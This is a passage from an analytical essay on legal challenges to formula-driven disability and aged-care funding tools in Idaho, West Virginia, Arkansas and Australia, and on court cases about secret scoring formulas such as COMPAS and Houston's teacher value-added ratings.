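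He also ruled on who would help people appeal. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, told the court that a hearing usually took two to four hours, plus many hours of preparation, and that none of her clients could manage one alone. Some 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When lawyers asked Christensen how the department made sure that appeals got filed for people with nobody willing to volunteer, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

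The judge ordered the department to produce four plans within 90 days:

- to let people see the parts of the SIB-R they needed and put disputed parts before the hearing officer
- to obtain a commitment from a suitable person to help each participant before confirming a cut
- to define "health and safety" and the documents needed to prove it
- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly

None of these gave the hearing officer power to change a budget. An appellant with the booklet could now prove an input error and get the case sent back. If the tool had missed a serious need, she could base her argument on a written health and safety standard. The judge in effect left formula errors to testing outside the hearing. This works only if someone does the testing, but it is probably the right place for those errors, because one wrong weight affects hundreds of people and a single appellant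 has little chance of finding it.

The plaintiffs won only part of their case. The judge dismissed their claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face. He also refused to rule that every budget cut would put a person at serious risk of ending up in an institution, because that depended on the facts of each case.

### A replacement that Idaho could not use

The parties settled later in 2016. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), the state admitted no fault but promised to replace the budget tool, aiming to finish in about two years. Until then, each person would keep their highest budget since July 2011, unless the old tool produced a higher one. This protects long-standing participants well, but someone who joined years later has presumably only had budgets from the old tool, so even their highest budget came from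 the formula that the judge found unreliable.

The state chose the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A), published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. For each of its 49 items, the assessor rates from 0 to 4 what kind of support the person needs, how often, and for how long in a day, and tries to get the person to agree to the rating. The department planned to use the resulting support level and the person's living arrangement to look up a typical package of services in a table. The price of that package would be the person's budget.

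This method was more open than the old one. The proposed letter would have listed every rating, the scoring key, the services in the package and their prices. But the publisher would not let participants see the manual that assessors used to choose the ratings. In August 2023, in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, federal Magistrate Judge Dale refused to let the state withhold the manual throughout the appeals process. Only the manual listed what an assessor should consider when rating an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, a participant could see that she had scored 2 but could not effectively cross-examine the assessor about whether 2 was right.

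Dale held only that all or part of the manual might be necessary once a person received a letter that triggered the right to appeal. She suggested alternatives, such as giving appellants access to independent assessors who had the manual and could testify. The department offered a new assessment by someone else, but she doubted that this would do more than postpone the problem. A second assessor following the same unseen instructions could repeat the first one's mistake.

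The publisher refused to change its position, although it advertised the manual for sale on its website. It had already given notice that it would not renew its contract, and the state lost access to the tool. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) records that the state asked the court to reconsider and lost again in March 2024.

The plaintiffs won the right to challenge a tool that nobody in Idaho would ever use. They blamed the state for buying a secret test, but Judge Winmill disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had compared three tools before the state chose this one, and apparently nobody had thought to ask about the manual. Winmill did hold the department in civil contempt, but for missing a June 2022 deadline. The department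 had decided on its own to delay when federal funding conditions might have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. He called the question of substantial compliance close and ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He also said that federal courts are not at their best when supervising such settlements.

By then the court had appointed a special master, Ruby Moore, to help the parties choose and introduce another tool. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025) reported in September that three candidate tools remained and that people with disabilities and parents would rate them. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a January paper in its records, described the department as "back to square one" and gave lawmakers the option of withdrawing money they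 had approved in 2022 for services under the settlement. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *What's New* page lists a final recommendation on the tool in February 2026, a special master's report on 13 October and information about a "LON Pilot" on 21 October.

### West Virginia's proprietary algorithm

West Virginia's programme for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities used an algorithm owned by a contractor, APS Healthcare. The state once approved services above the calculated budget for people who showed that they needed them. When it largely stopped doing so, the budget went from presumptive to nearly binding, although the algorithm had not changed.

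In *Michael T. v. Bowling*, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in September 2016, again mainly on due process grounds. People could not find out how the algorithm weighed their circumstances, so they had no ascertainable standard to argue from when they appealed. This comes closer to a ruling on the hearing than the Ninth Circuit's decision did, because appellants who do not know the standard cannot know what they have to prove. But the judge did not hold that a state may never use an algorithm to set a budget, or that a hearing officer must always be free to depart from one.

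The later history supports that reading. The state replaced the algorithm with a more open method and a route for exceptions, and the court lifted the injunction in 2018. The programme's current rules are in the West Virginia Bureau for Medical Services' *Chapter 513 Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities Waiver (IDDW)* (2026), which took effect on 1 August 2026. The bureau published public comments on the rules with its responses.

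West Virginia's litigation ended in about two years, while Idaho's remains unresolved after ten. Part of the difference may be luck, since Idaho's replacement depended on a publisher that wanted to protect its manual, whereas a state that writes its own table can disclose it.

### Arkansas and the missing rulemaking

Arkansas nurses used to recommend hours of home care based on their own judgment. Starting in 2016, a formula used the answers to a long questionnaire to sort people into about two dozen resource groups, each with a fixed number of hours. This change cut Bradley Ledgerwood's hours from 56 to 32. The group's hours were binding, so an appellant could gain hours only by showing that a wrong answer had put him in the wrong group.

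The litigation uncovered clear errors in the formula. The software ignored some problems caused by diabetes, and it miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. These are real examples of the kind of error illustrated by Ms A's memory weight. Lawyers had to question the people behind the system to find them, and an ordinary hearing over one person's hours was unlikely to uncover them.

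The two main Arkansas rulings rested on notice and public comment rather than on those errors. In the federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, the state's letters did not adequately explain why people were losing hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula because the plaintiffs were likely to show that the state had not properly submitted it for public comment. A trial judge struck the rule down in 2018, and the state moved to a different method the next year.

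A successful rulemaking challenge stops the formula for everybody at once, including people who would never have appealed. But the state can publish the same formula, take comments and adopt it again. The 32 hours would then have better legal support without being any closer to what Ledgerwood needs. Public comment might have exposed the diabetes and cerebral palsy errors, but only if the state had released the actual code and somebody had tested it, because a description of the intended formula would not have shown them.

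### When the formula decides whether a person gets any care

These three disputes were mostly about how much care people received. Many states also use a formula to decide who qualifies for care, and the comparison by Osman and colleagues shows how much those formulas can differ. On a point scale like Missouri's, where a person needs 18 points, someone with 15 can reach the threshold through several small corrections, so she has reason to dispute almost every answer. Under a rule that requires a need for help with three daily activities, someone credited with two must prove a third. If bathing already counts, proving that she needs much more help with it than the assessor thought won't help her qualify.

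An uncorrected answer can also do more harm at an eligibility threshold than in Idaho, where it might reduce a larger budget by a few thousand dollars. At a threshold, the same mistake can deprive a person of the whole budget, and she remains ineligible if a hearing officer corrects one answer but her score is still a point short.

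## Australia's rule that assessors may not override the algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much funding an older Australian gets for long-term help at home. Neither the assessor who interviews the person nor the official who signs the decision may change the result. The Idaho and Arkansas disputes were largely about what could happen after someone appealed. Australia's restriction starts earlier, at the initial assessment, and also applies to anyone who later reviews the assessment or decision.

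### From the interview to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool combines a long questionnaire with an algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's public *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026) explains how the questionnaire works. An assessor goes through it with the older person, covering medical conditions, memory, mood, safety at home, and everyday tasks such as walking and bathing.

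Some answers open further questions, according to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), a government guide for staff who use the software. For example, if someone is not managing their urinary incontinence, extra questions appear, and an assessor without clinical qualifications must involve a clinical colleague to complete them. Other answers lead to one or more of 11 validated scales, which are established tests, such as the Geriatric Depression Scale, that exist independently of this tool. The assessor can list up to ten health conditions.

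The result appears only after the assessor has finalised the questionnaire, which also locks the answers. The algorithm reaches it in three layers:

1. It starts with what the person can and cannot do.
2. It looks at how well those needs are already being met, for instance by a relative.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make life harder for this person than for others who look the same on the first two layers. Poor sight, several illnesses at once or the lack of a carer can all count.

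The first two layers are written criteria. The third is a set of regression equations, much like the formula for Ms A's hours. If Ms A lived in Australia, her assessor could list epilepsy among her health conditions, but the equations would determine whether that raised her funding.

The algorithm either finds the person ineligible or places them in the Commonwealth Home Support Program, which provides basic services, or in one of eight ongoing levels of a newer programme, Support at Home. When Support at Home began, its lowest level was worth about $11,000 a year and its highest about $78,000. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. Someone can therefore get the right level but wait too long for it, or get the wrong level without a long wait.

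An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the department says it is not aware of anyone using AI to conduct these assessments. That may well be right, but it makes little difference to an appeal, because a delegate who must accept an algorithm's output has no more freedom when the algorithm is a simple regression than when it is a neural network.

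### How assessors lost the override

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law include talking points for phone calls to every assessment organisation just before the change. Officials were to explain that a new edition of the assessment manual had "clarified" when an assessor could override the tool. Assessors could now override it only for short-term pathways, such as restorative care or end-of-life care, and for residential care. If an assessor planned to recommend ongoing home support, the tool's result "must be accepted". If asked whether assessors could override the tool for First Nations people, officials were to say no, but that assessors should consider culturally appropriate scales.

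The papers give as the reason section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level. Officials said the section was too prescriptive to allow a level different from the tool's result.

The current rules for assessors are in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026). They work out roughly like this:

| The tool's result | What the assessor wants to recommend | Allowed? |
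|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | Level 6 | No |
| Basic home support | Any of the eight levels | No |
| Ineligible | Any ongoing home support | No |
| Any of the eight levels | Short-term restorative care | Yes |
| Basic home support | Short-term restorative care | No |
| Basic home support or any level | Residential care without ongoing home support | Yes |
| Any of the eight levels | Basic home support | Only for clients of one disability programme |

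According to the last row, assessors cannot lawfully move a person from one of the eight levels to basic support, because the criteria do not allow it. Yet the same row permits that move for clients of the Disability Support for Older Australians program, who would have their disability funding capped if they accepted Support at Home. Another provision may authorise the exception. If not, the criteria are less rigid than the department claims.

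People who already have funding also have some protection. If a review returns a level below the client's existing one, My Aged Care instructs the assessor to recommend the existing level. This protection doesn't cover new applicants, even those with identical needs.

The software still has an override button that lets an assessor change a level 5 to a level 6, and it asks for a reason and a written explanation. Assessors must not use it for this purpose, and delegates must not approve the result if they do. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day, at first with what it called a "supportive and educational approach". Letting assessors change levels again would require a change in the law but apparently little programming.

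### Do the Rules require it?

The department has a decent legal argument. The Aged Care Act requires a delegate to decide a person's level according to criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. If the Rules define level 5 and the person meets the definition, the delegate cannot award level 6, just as the judge in Carmen Campbell's case could not ignore the disability grid.

When officials cite section 81-10, they accurately tell an assessor why she can't award level 6, but they don't explain why the government wanted to remove the override. *What are human assessors good for*, published in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the Rules took effect. The Rules therefore put into law a policy the government had already chosen.

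In an internal email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the third, the regression equations for compounding factors. The department used the same approach for its residential care algorithm. If a delegate is bound because the Rules set the criteria, it is less clear what binds her to equations that the Rules leave out.

If the Rules validly refer to whatever the tool calculates, part of the binding rule sits outside the published law, and the department could in principle change people's levels by changing an equation. If they don't, a delegate might be free to judge the compounding factors for herself. A court would have to settle this from the exact wording, but the department can't rely on section 81-10 to make the equations binding without showing that the section covers them. Ms A's state faces the same choice between treating the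 calculation as a rule and treating it as evidence.

The official also wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A regression is easy to inspect for anyone who has the equations, but the department did not publish details for almost another year.

### What 22,002 assessments could prove

Officials have relied heavily on the size of the trial behind the algorithm. Over three months from April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments with an earlier version of the tool. The department then asked Taylor Fry, an analytics firm, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

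Taylor Fry's reviewers examined the data but not the model. They mainly had in mind a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding, and they thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before money depended on it. They said the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision was "an important consideration" in their opinion. Whether the system would work well enough without that human was outside their scope. They also urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

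Some of the data were thin. Participation was under 3 per cent for the depression scale and for each of two incontinence scales. That is at most about 660 people per scale:

0.03 × 22,002 ≈ 660

The reviewers thought this probably happened because few participants met the criteria for these tests, which seems reasonable. But 660 people spread over today's eight levels is only about 80 per level, and a model would have to estimate from them how much a condition such as severe depression adds to a person's needs. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests until the department reminded them halfway through.

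Aged Care Guide reports evidence from Senate estimates, where senators question officials, that the algorithm was never trialled before its rollout. This is consistent with the 22,002 trial assessments, which tested the questions and gathered data for building a classification system. A trial of the finished algorithm would have meant running it on new people and comparing the levels it assigned with what they turned out to need. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials also acknowledged they had not consulted anyone on the final version.

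Even the right level of support for a person is unclear. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts estimated from people's answers how much support they would need, and that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or how they fare. An algorithm that perfectly reproduced such estimates would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

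The same article makes a statistical objection that needs some care. It argues that each of the 11 scales has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. If each scale gave the correct score 95 per cent of the time, and errors on different scales were unrelated, the chance that all 11 were correct would be

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

So 43 per cent of people would have at least one wrong score. But few people take all 11 tests, a slightly wrong score will often leave the level unchanged, and two errors may cancel out. The objection is a good reason to measure how often the final levels are wrong, but we can't calculate that rate from it.

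### The case for accepting the result

If assessors could override the tool freely, one might put Ms A at level 4 and another in the next town might put her at level 6, so her funding would depend on who visited. The department wants assessors to be able to tell people that their level is "the same as other people who have similar needs". Consistency is a serious argument for the rule, and it is one reason the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the disability grid.

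Overrides could also increase spending. Adjacent levels of Support at Home differ by about $9,600 a year on average, so if delegates raised one person in ten by one level, the extra cost would be roughly $96 million a year for every 100,000 people. Staff would probably use overrides mostly to raise funding. When Idaho officials reconsidered some of the old tool's budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of them. If total funding is fixed, a higher level for Ms A may mean that someone else, whom the assessor never meets, waits longer.

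The fairness argument works only if the questionnaire captures what matters, however. Two women may give identical answers while one of them needs somebody in the house at night. Giving both level 4 treats their forms alike, but it does not treat their needs alike. And a government that worries about inconsistent assessors could require written reasons and a second official's approval, both of which the existing software and procedure already provide for. (Whether such overrides would make the levels more accurate is a separate, empirical question.)

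The people who worked on the tool seem to have expected it to include an override. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped design it, called the version without one a fundamental betrayal of the group's intention (HelloCare, 2026). HelloCare also reports that assessors had been told they could exercise clinical judgment over the algorithm's outputs, and that this ability was then removed without an announcement. The claim that there was no announcement is a little unfair, because the department emailed and phoned assessment organisations, though only on the eve of the change, when they could hardly object in time.

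At the Senate inquiry, independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and their written observations did not count. The department generally answers that assessors exercise judgment while filling in the questionnaire. They do use judgment at that stage, since deciding whether someone needs "some help" with bathing takes skill, and careless answers can make even a good algorithm produce the wrong result.

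The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that when the tool returns a level that looks wrong, the department has pointed to the information assessors entered. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". Ryan was right. If the department assumes that every bad result comes from an input error, it has no reason to look for errors in the formula or cases the formula fits poorly.

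Critics, including Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, often compare the tool with Robodebt, the unlawful scheme in which the government used averaged income figures to raise debts against welfare recipients. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* rejects the comparison because Robodebt notices went out without human involvement in individual cases, whereas here an assessor still interviews each person. The interview should catch many factual mistakes, but it offers less protection when the assessor can see that the result is wrong and has to recommend it anyway.

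### Changing the answers instead

From 29 June 2026, the department gave delegates another way to deal with a wrong result. They can send a finalised questionnaire back to the assessor once per assessment. The assessor corrects the errors and resubmits it, and the algorithm runs again. Before that date, a delegate who found an error had to request a correction within 42 days of the decision.

This change helps anyone whose assessment contains wrong answers. If the assessor marked Ms A as independent in the bath when she isn't, the delegate can now get that fixed before making a decision, without an appeal. But if the answers are right and the algorithm gives too little weight to seizures, the delegate has no wrong answer to correct. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said the function creates inefficiencies while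 avoiding deeper questions about the tool. HelloCare called it a modest administrative fix.

A worse problem is that the rule encourages assessors to change answers to get the level they want. An assessor may be sure that Ms A needs level 6 when the tool returns level 4. She may not change the level, but she can ask the delegate to send back the answers. Many of these are judgment calls, so she might change "some help" to "a lot of help" because she has fairly reconsidered, or because the change gets Ms A to level 6. Nobody else can easily tell which reason led to the change, and the assessor may not be entirely sure herself.

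Suppose assessors do this fairly often. Providers use the support plan, which draws on the answers, to plan a person's care, so they may send someone to help Ms A with bathing when she really needs company at night. The department also loses information. An override comes with a stated reason, so if 500 assessors cited night-time seizures, the department would know the tool had a gap. If they altered bathing scores instead, the changes would look like corrected mistakes.

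The exaggeration could also distort the algorithm over time, because the department uses past assessments to refine it. If assessors inflate the answers of people with moderate needs, the records will link high scores to moderate needs. A new version fitted to those records may then award less for a high score, leaving too little for people whose assessors answered honestly.

Assessors have a clear incentive to inflate answers, though none of this proves that they do. The incentive works against the consistency that the government wants, because an assessor who is willing to inflate answers gets more for her clients than one who isn't. Allowing only one resubmission limits the gaming, but it also means that if the delegate finds a second genuine mistake after the first has gone back, it can't be corrected quickly by resubmission.

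### What Parliament and the Ombudsman did in 2026

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the tool. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from across the parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

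The opposition's health spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, went further and put forward a bill that would let people override the algorithm again. The Senate passed it on 2 July. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. An online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says the government is blocking it there. The petition is a partisan source, but the later calls for new legislation are consistent with its account.

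The petitioner also describes a partner with a brain tumour who was on level 3 of four under the old scheme and was reassessed at level 3 of eight under the new one, a much lower position. If this person already had funding, the instruction to keep a client's existing level should have prevented a cut. Either the instruction didn't cover the case or somebody failed to follow it. A reviewer could correct a failure to follow the instruction without overriding the algorithm.

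The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. On 26 October, the Ombudsman published his report, which EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was to let people seek a review, read a plain-language explanation and look up the rules and algorithms behind a decision. The second was to give some body the job of checking automated decisions.

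The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had said that it was not a black box. They may both have been right, because the official was describing how simple the equations were and the Ombudsman was describing how little outsiders could learn about them. The October release could settle the matter, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. That is a sensible test, because an explanation that lists every factor but leaves out a coefficient can't be used to check whether Ms A should be at level 4.

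In response, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His report is strong evidence that the department ran the system badly and explained it poorly, but his investigation did not test whether the levels were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong one.

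His main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The algorithm's result would then be a default rather than binding. "Best interests" is a broad test, since more funding is in almost anyone's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

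In an interim report on 26 November, a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, writes that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and higher costs, and that elderly people were ending up in hospital before they received support. Whether an override would reduce these delays depends on which algorithm it covers. A classification that is too low leaves someone with too little help, while a separate priority category affects how long they wait. An assessor who could change only the classification might not be able to help someone who is waiting too long.

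The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both the classification and the priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. How much the new route helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. Idaho left its "health and safety" test undefined, so people had to guess what to prove. Ms A, who currently has nowhere to take her complaint, will be able to use the new route if night-time seizures count as exceptional, but not if it covers only problems such as administrative breakdowns.

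### What a tribunal can do about it

Someone who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the decision notice to ask the department to reconsider it, and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Reviewers have varied or set aside 132 results, according to Aged Care Guide, presumably often by changing the assessment answers.

The tribunal has stronger formal powers than most American hearing officers. It usually looks at the whole case afresh, hears new evidence and decides what the correct or preferable decision is. But Australian lawyers say that it "stands in the shoes" of the delegate who made the original decision, which means it can generally do only what the delegate could lawfully have done. A rule that binds the delegate therefore binds the tribunal too.

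The tribunal's power to depart from the no-override rule therefore depends on the rule's legal source. A departmental manual is policy, and the Federal Court held in *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1979) that the tribunal's predecessor could not apply government policy without deciding for itself whether the result was right. The tribunal could award level 6 for a good reason if the manual alone stopped delegates from doing so, but if section 81-10 stops them, the tribunal has to apply the section even when it thinks the outcome is poor.

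For Ms A, the tribunal could find, based on her sister's evidence, that she needs more help in the bath and have her level reassessed. It could also accept all of her neurologist's evidence about the seizures and still leave her level unchanged. It is unclear how the tribunal would deal with the regression equations. It must reach the correct decision under the Rules, so it needs to know how compounding factors affect the level. If the Rules do not contain the equations, the tribunal has to ask the department to run them or decide that it is not bound by them.

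### Disability budgets under a set method

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, has been moving towards a similar arrangement. Healthed considers it a closer parallel than Robodebt because it too involves tools that score disability using weightings the government has not published.

Under the scheme's original planning model, a delegate decides which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for the person. If a hypothetical Mr B asks for 30 hours of support a week and gets 20, the tribunal can hear from his occupational therapist about his needs, decide for itself that 30 hours are reasonable and necessary, and put them in his plan.

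In 2024 Parliament legislated for a different kind of plan. An assessor measures the person's need for support, and a set method then turns the assessment into a total budget, which the person can spend fairly flexibly. If the method gives Mr B $60,000, he has to show that the assessment was wrong or that someone misapplied the method to get a larger plan. Evidence that he needs 30 hours of help is no longer enough on its own.

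The press reported in late 2025 that the tribunal would lose its power to change a person's plan and could only send the person for another assessment. The government has said that people keep their right of review. Both accounts can be largely true, because Parliament can leave a tribunal's general powers untouched and still shrink them in practice by removing the delegate's discretion. On ordinary principles, the tribunal can set aside a decision and replace it, but only with one that the delegate could have made. If the method allows only $60,000 for a given assessment, neither the delegate nor the tribunal can approve $75,000.

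How the law treats the assessment therefore matters more than any general promise of review. A tribunal that can make its own findings about Mr B's needs, and have the budget recalculated from them, can still correct input errors. If it can only order a fresh assessment, the outcome depends on another assessor, who will probably use the same questionnaire and follow the same instructions. Magistrate Judge Dale had the same worry about reassessment in Idaho. Mr B could win at the tribunal, wait for his new assessment and still get the same $60,000.

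## Hearings in which the tool's logic is hidden

Suppose Ms A's hearing officer is free to award any number of hours. The agency presents a letter that says 14 hours and explains that a vendor's software produced the figure. The officer has the power to change it but almost no evidence for judging whether it is right. American judges dealt with a version of this problem long before agencies used computers to run benefits programs.

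### A telephone company and some secret percentages

In the 1920s the Ohio Bell Telephone Company raised its charges, on condition that it would refund whatever the state's Public Utilities Commission later found excessive. After years of evidence, the Commission valued the property the company used for telephone service within the state at $93.7 million as of June 1925. To decide whether the company had earned too much in later years, the Commission estimated the property's value for each year by multiplying the 1925 figure by a percentage, such as 98.73 percent for 1926 and 76.8 percent for 1932. It then ordered a refund of nearly $12 million.

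The Commission said it had taken the percentages from local tax values, a construction magazine and another court's findings on equipment prices. It had put none of this in evidence, and it refused the company's request to see the documents and answer them. At the 5.5 per cent return the Commission allowed for 1932, even a one-point drop in the percentage cut the profit the company could keep that year by about $51,500.

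In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1937), Justice Cardozo called this "condemnation without trial". A court could treat it as common knowledge that prices had fallen in the Depression, but not how far the price of telephone buildings had fallen in a given year. The state argued that the evidence still supported the percentages. It cited the findings on equipment prices, which rested largely on testimony that the Commission had received for limited purposes. Cardozo pointed out that equipment made up less than 30 per cent of the plant by the company's count, and that nobody outside the Commission knew how much weight it had given those prices. Ms A may be in the same position if the agency names every factor but does not disclose their weights.

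The secrecy also prevented the Ohio Supreme Court from reviewing the basis for the percentages. The court could look only at the record, which did not include that basis, yet it approved the percentages. A judge who reviews Ms A's 14 hours on a record without the tool's weights would be doing much the same.

Cardozo was writing about facts, so the case does not help Ms A challenge weights that the state has published as a rule. It fits fairly well when the weights exist only in a vendor's software.

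### Four reasons for the secrecy

A vendor may treat the formula as a trade secret, as in West Virginia. Or the agency may own the formula and keep it confidential, often because it fears that people will tailor their answers to it. A judge can order either one to disclose the formula, if necessary only to a few people who promise to keep it secret.

A disclosure order is less useful when the agency has lost its records or never kept any. If nobody can find the design notes, full disclosure will show that Ms A's memory weight is 1 but not that it should be 3. The agency would have to test the formula again or replace it. If the tool is a model made of several hundred decision trees, Ms A may not learn why she got 14 hours even if the agency hands over every tree.

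### The Houston teachers

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly on "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores, roughly by comparing the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. Teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 therefore got different ratings, though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

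In 2012 the district made low value-added results a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Texas law let a teacher facing dismissal bring a representative, cross-examine every adverse witness, present her own evidence and argue before the school board. But SAS would not give its algorithms even to the district, and the district did not check the scores, so no district witness could have told her whether her score was right.

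Nine teachers and their union sued the Houston Independent School District in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss their procedural due process claim. The district had conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

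Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district explained that it would have to pay for a new analysis of all teachers, which might change everybody's results. As a simplified example, suppose the pupils of three teachers improve by 4, 5 and 9 points, and each teacher's score is the difference from the average of 6. The scores are −2, −1 and +3. If the 9 is corrected to a 6, the average falls to 5 and the scores become −1, 0 and +1.

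The judge probably overstated the danger by calling this fragility a house of cards. The average includes thousands of teachers, so one mistake would usually change the others' scores very little.

 

But a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's category, and she had no way to rule out a bigger mistake, such as a whole school's results attached to the wrong pupils.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed after urine tests found traces of cocaine. They could question the laboratory's director, but the samples were gone, and the appeals court held that due process required a chance to test them independently. The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by making it reveal its secrets. The judge agreed, and said that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy without making SAS reveal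 them.

He counted a score as accurate as long as SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method. The teachers also challenged the method itself. Education Week (2017) reported their argument that it put teachers of English-language learners or high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores, which would be a case of poor fit. They lost this challenge because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as the tools are rational.

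The ruling was not a final judgment. The union's president identified twelve members as losing their contracts over low scores, but all twelve had left or moved jobs without a full dismissal hearing. The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended value-added dismissals in Houston in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

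### A secret risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he was the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk scores, and imposed terms that included six years of confinement.

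Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose the tool's weights. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) rejected this argument for the state supreme court. Loomis had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, including one that recorded 12 arrests, and the judge had seen nothing more. Loomis could have pointed out an error in the number of arrests, but he could not have found a mistake in how the tool counted them toward his scores.

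The court restricted how judges use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how long a sentence should be, and they may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. Every report must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raise questions about how it treats minority offenders, and that it needs constant monitoring.

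These warnings are better than nothing, but they are hard to act on. A judge who reads them learns that a score of 8 may be wrong, but not whether it should be a 5 or a 10. The rule that the score may not be the deciding factor is easy to satisfy. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and a judge who has listed other reasons can nearly always say that.

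### The parole board's copy of COMPAS

New York's parole board must consider COMPAS scores, and if it refuses release in a way that departs from them, it must give an individual reason. Several people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children sued the board. They argued that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them, when the Constitution entitles young offenders to a meaningful chance of release. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, had a high score for violence at 26 for a conviction at 13. (The other seven had favourable scores and the board had refused them anyway.)

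Northpointe's documents showed that age affected the scores, but not by how much. In February 2021 the court ordered the company to produce the regression models for two scales and the offender records behind them. Only eight named lawyers could see the material, and they could not discuss it with their clients. The lawyers could not understand it, so they asked to show it to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University.

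In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Northpointe said that giving Rudin access to its confidential material would threaten its existence, since she had publicly said that somebody should put it out of business. The magistrate judge found her comments troubling but allowed her access because she had never worked for a competitor, she had sworn to obey the protective order, and her dislike of the product was not evidence that she would break that oath.

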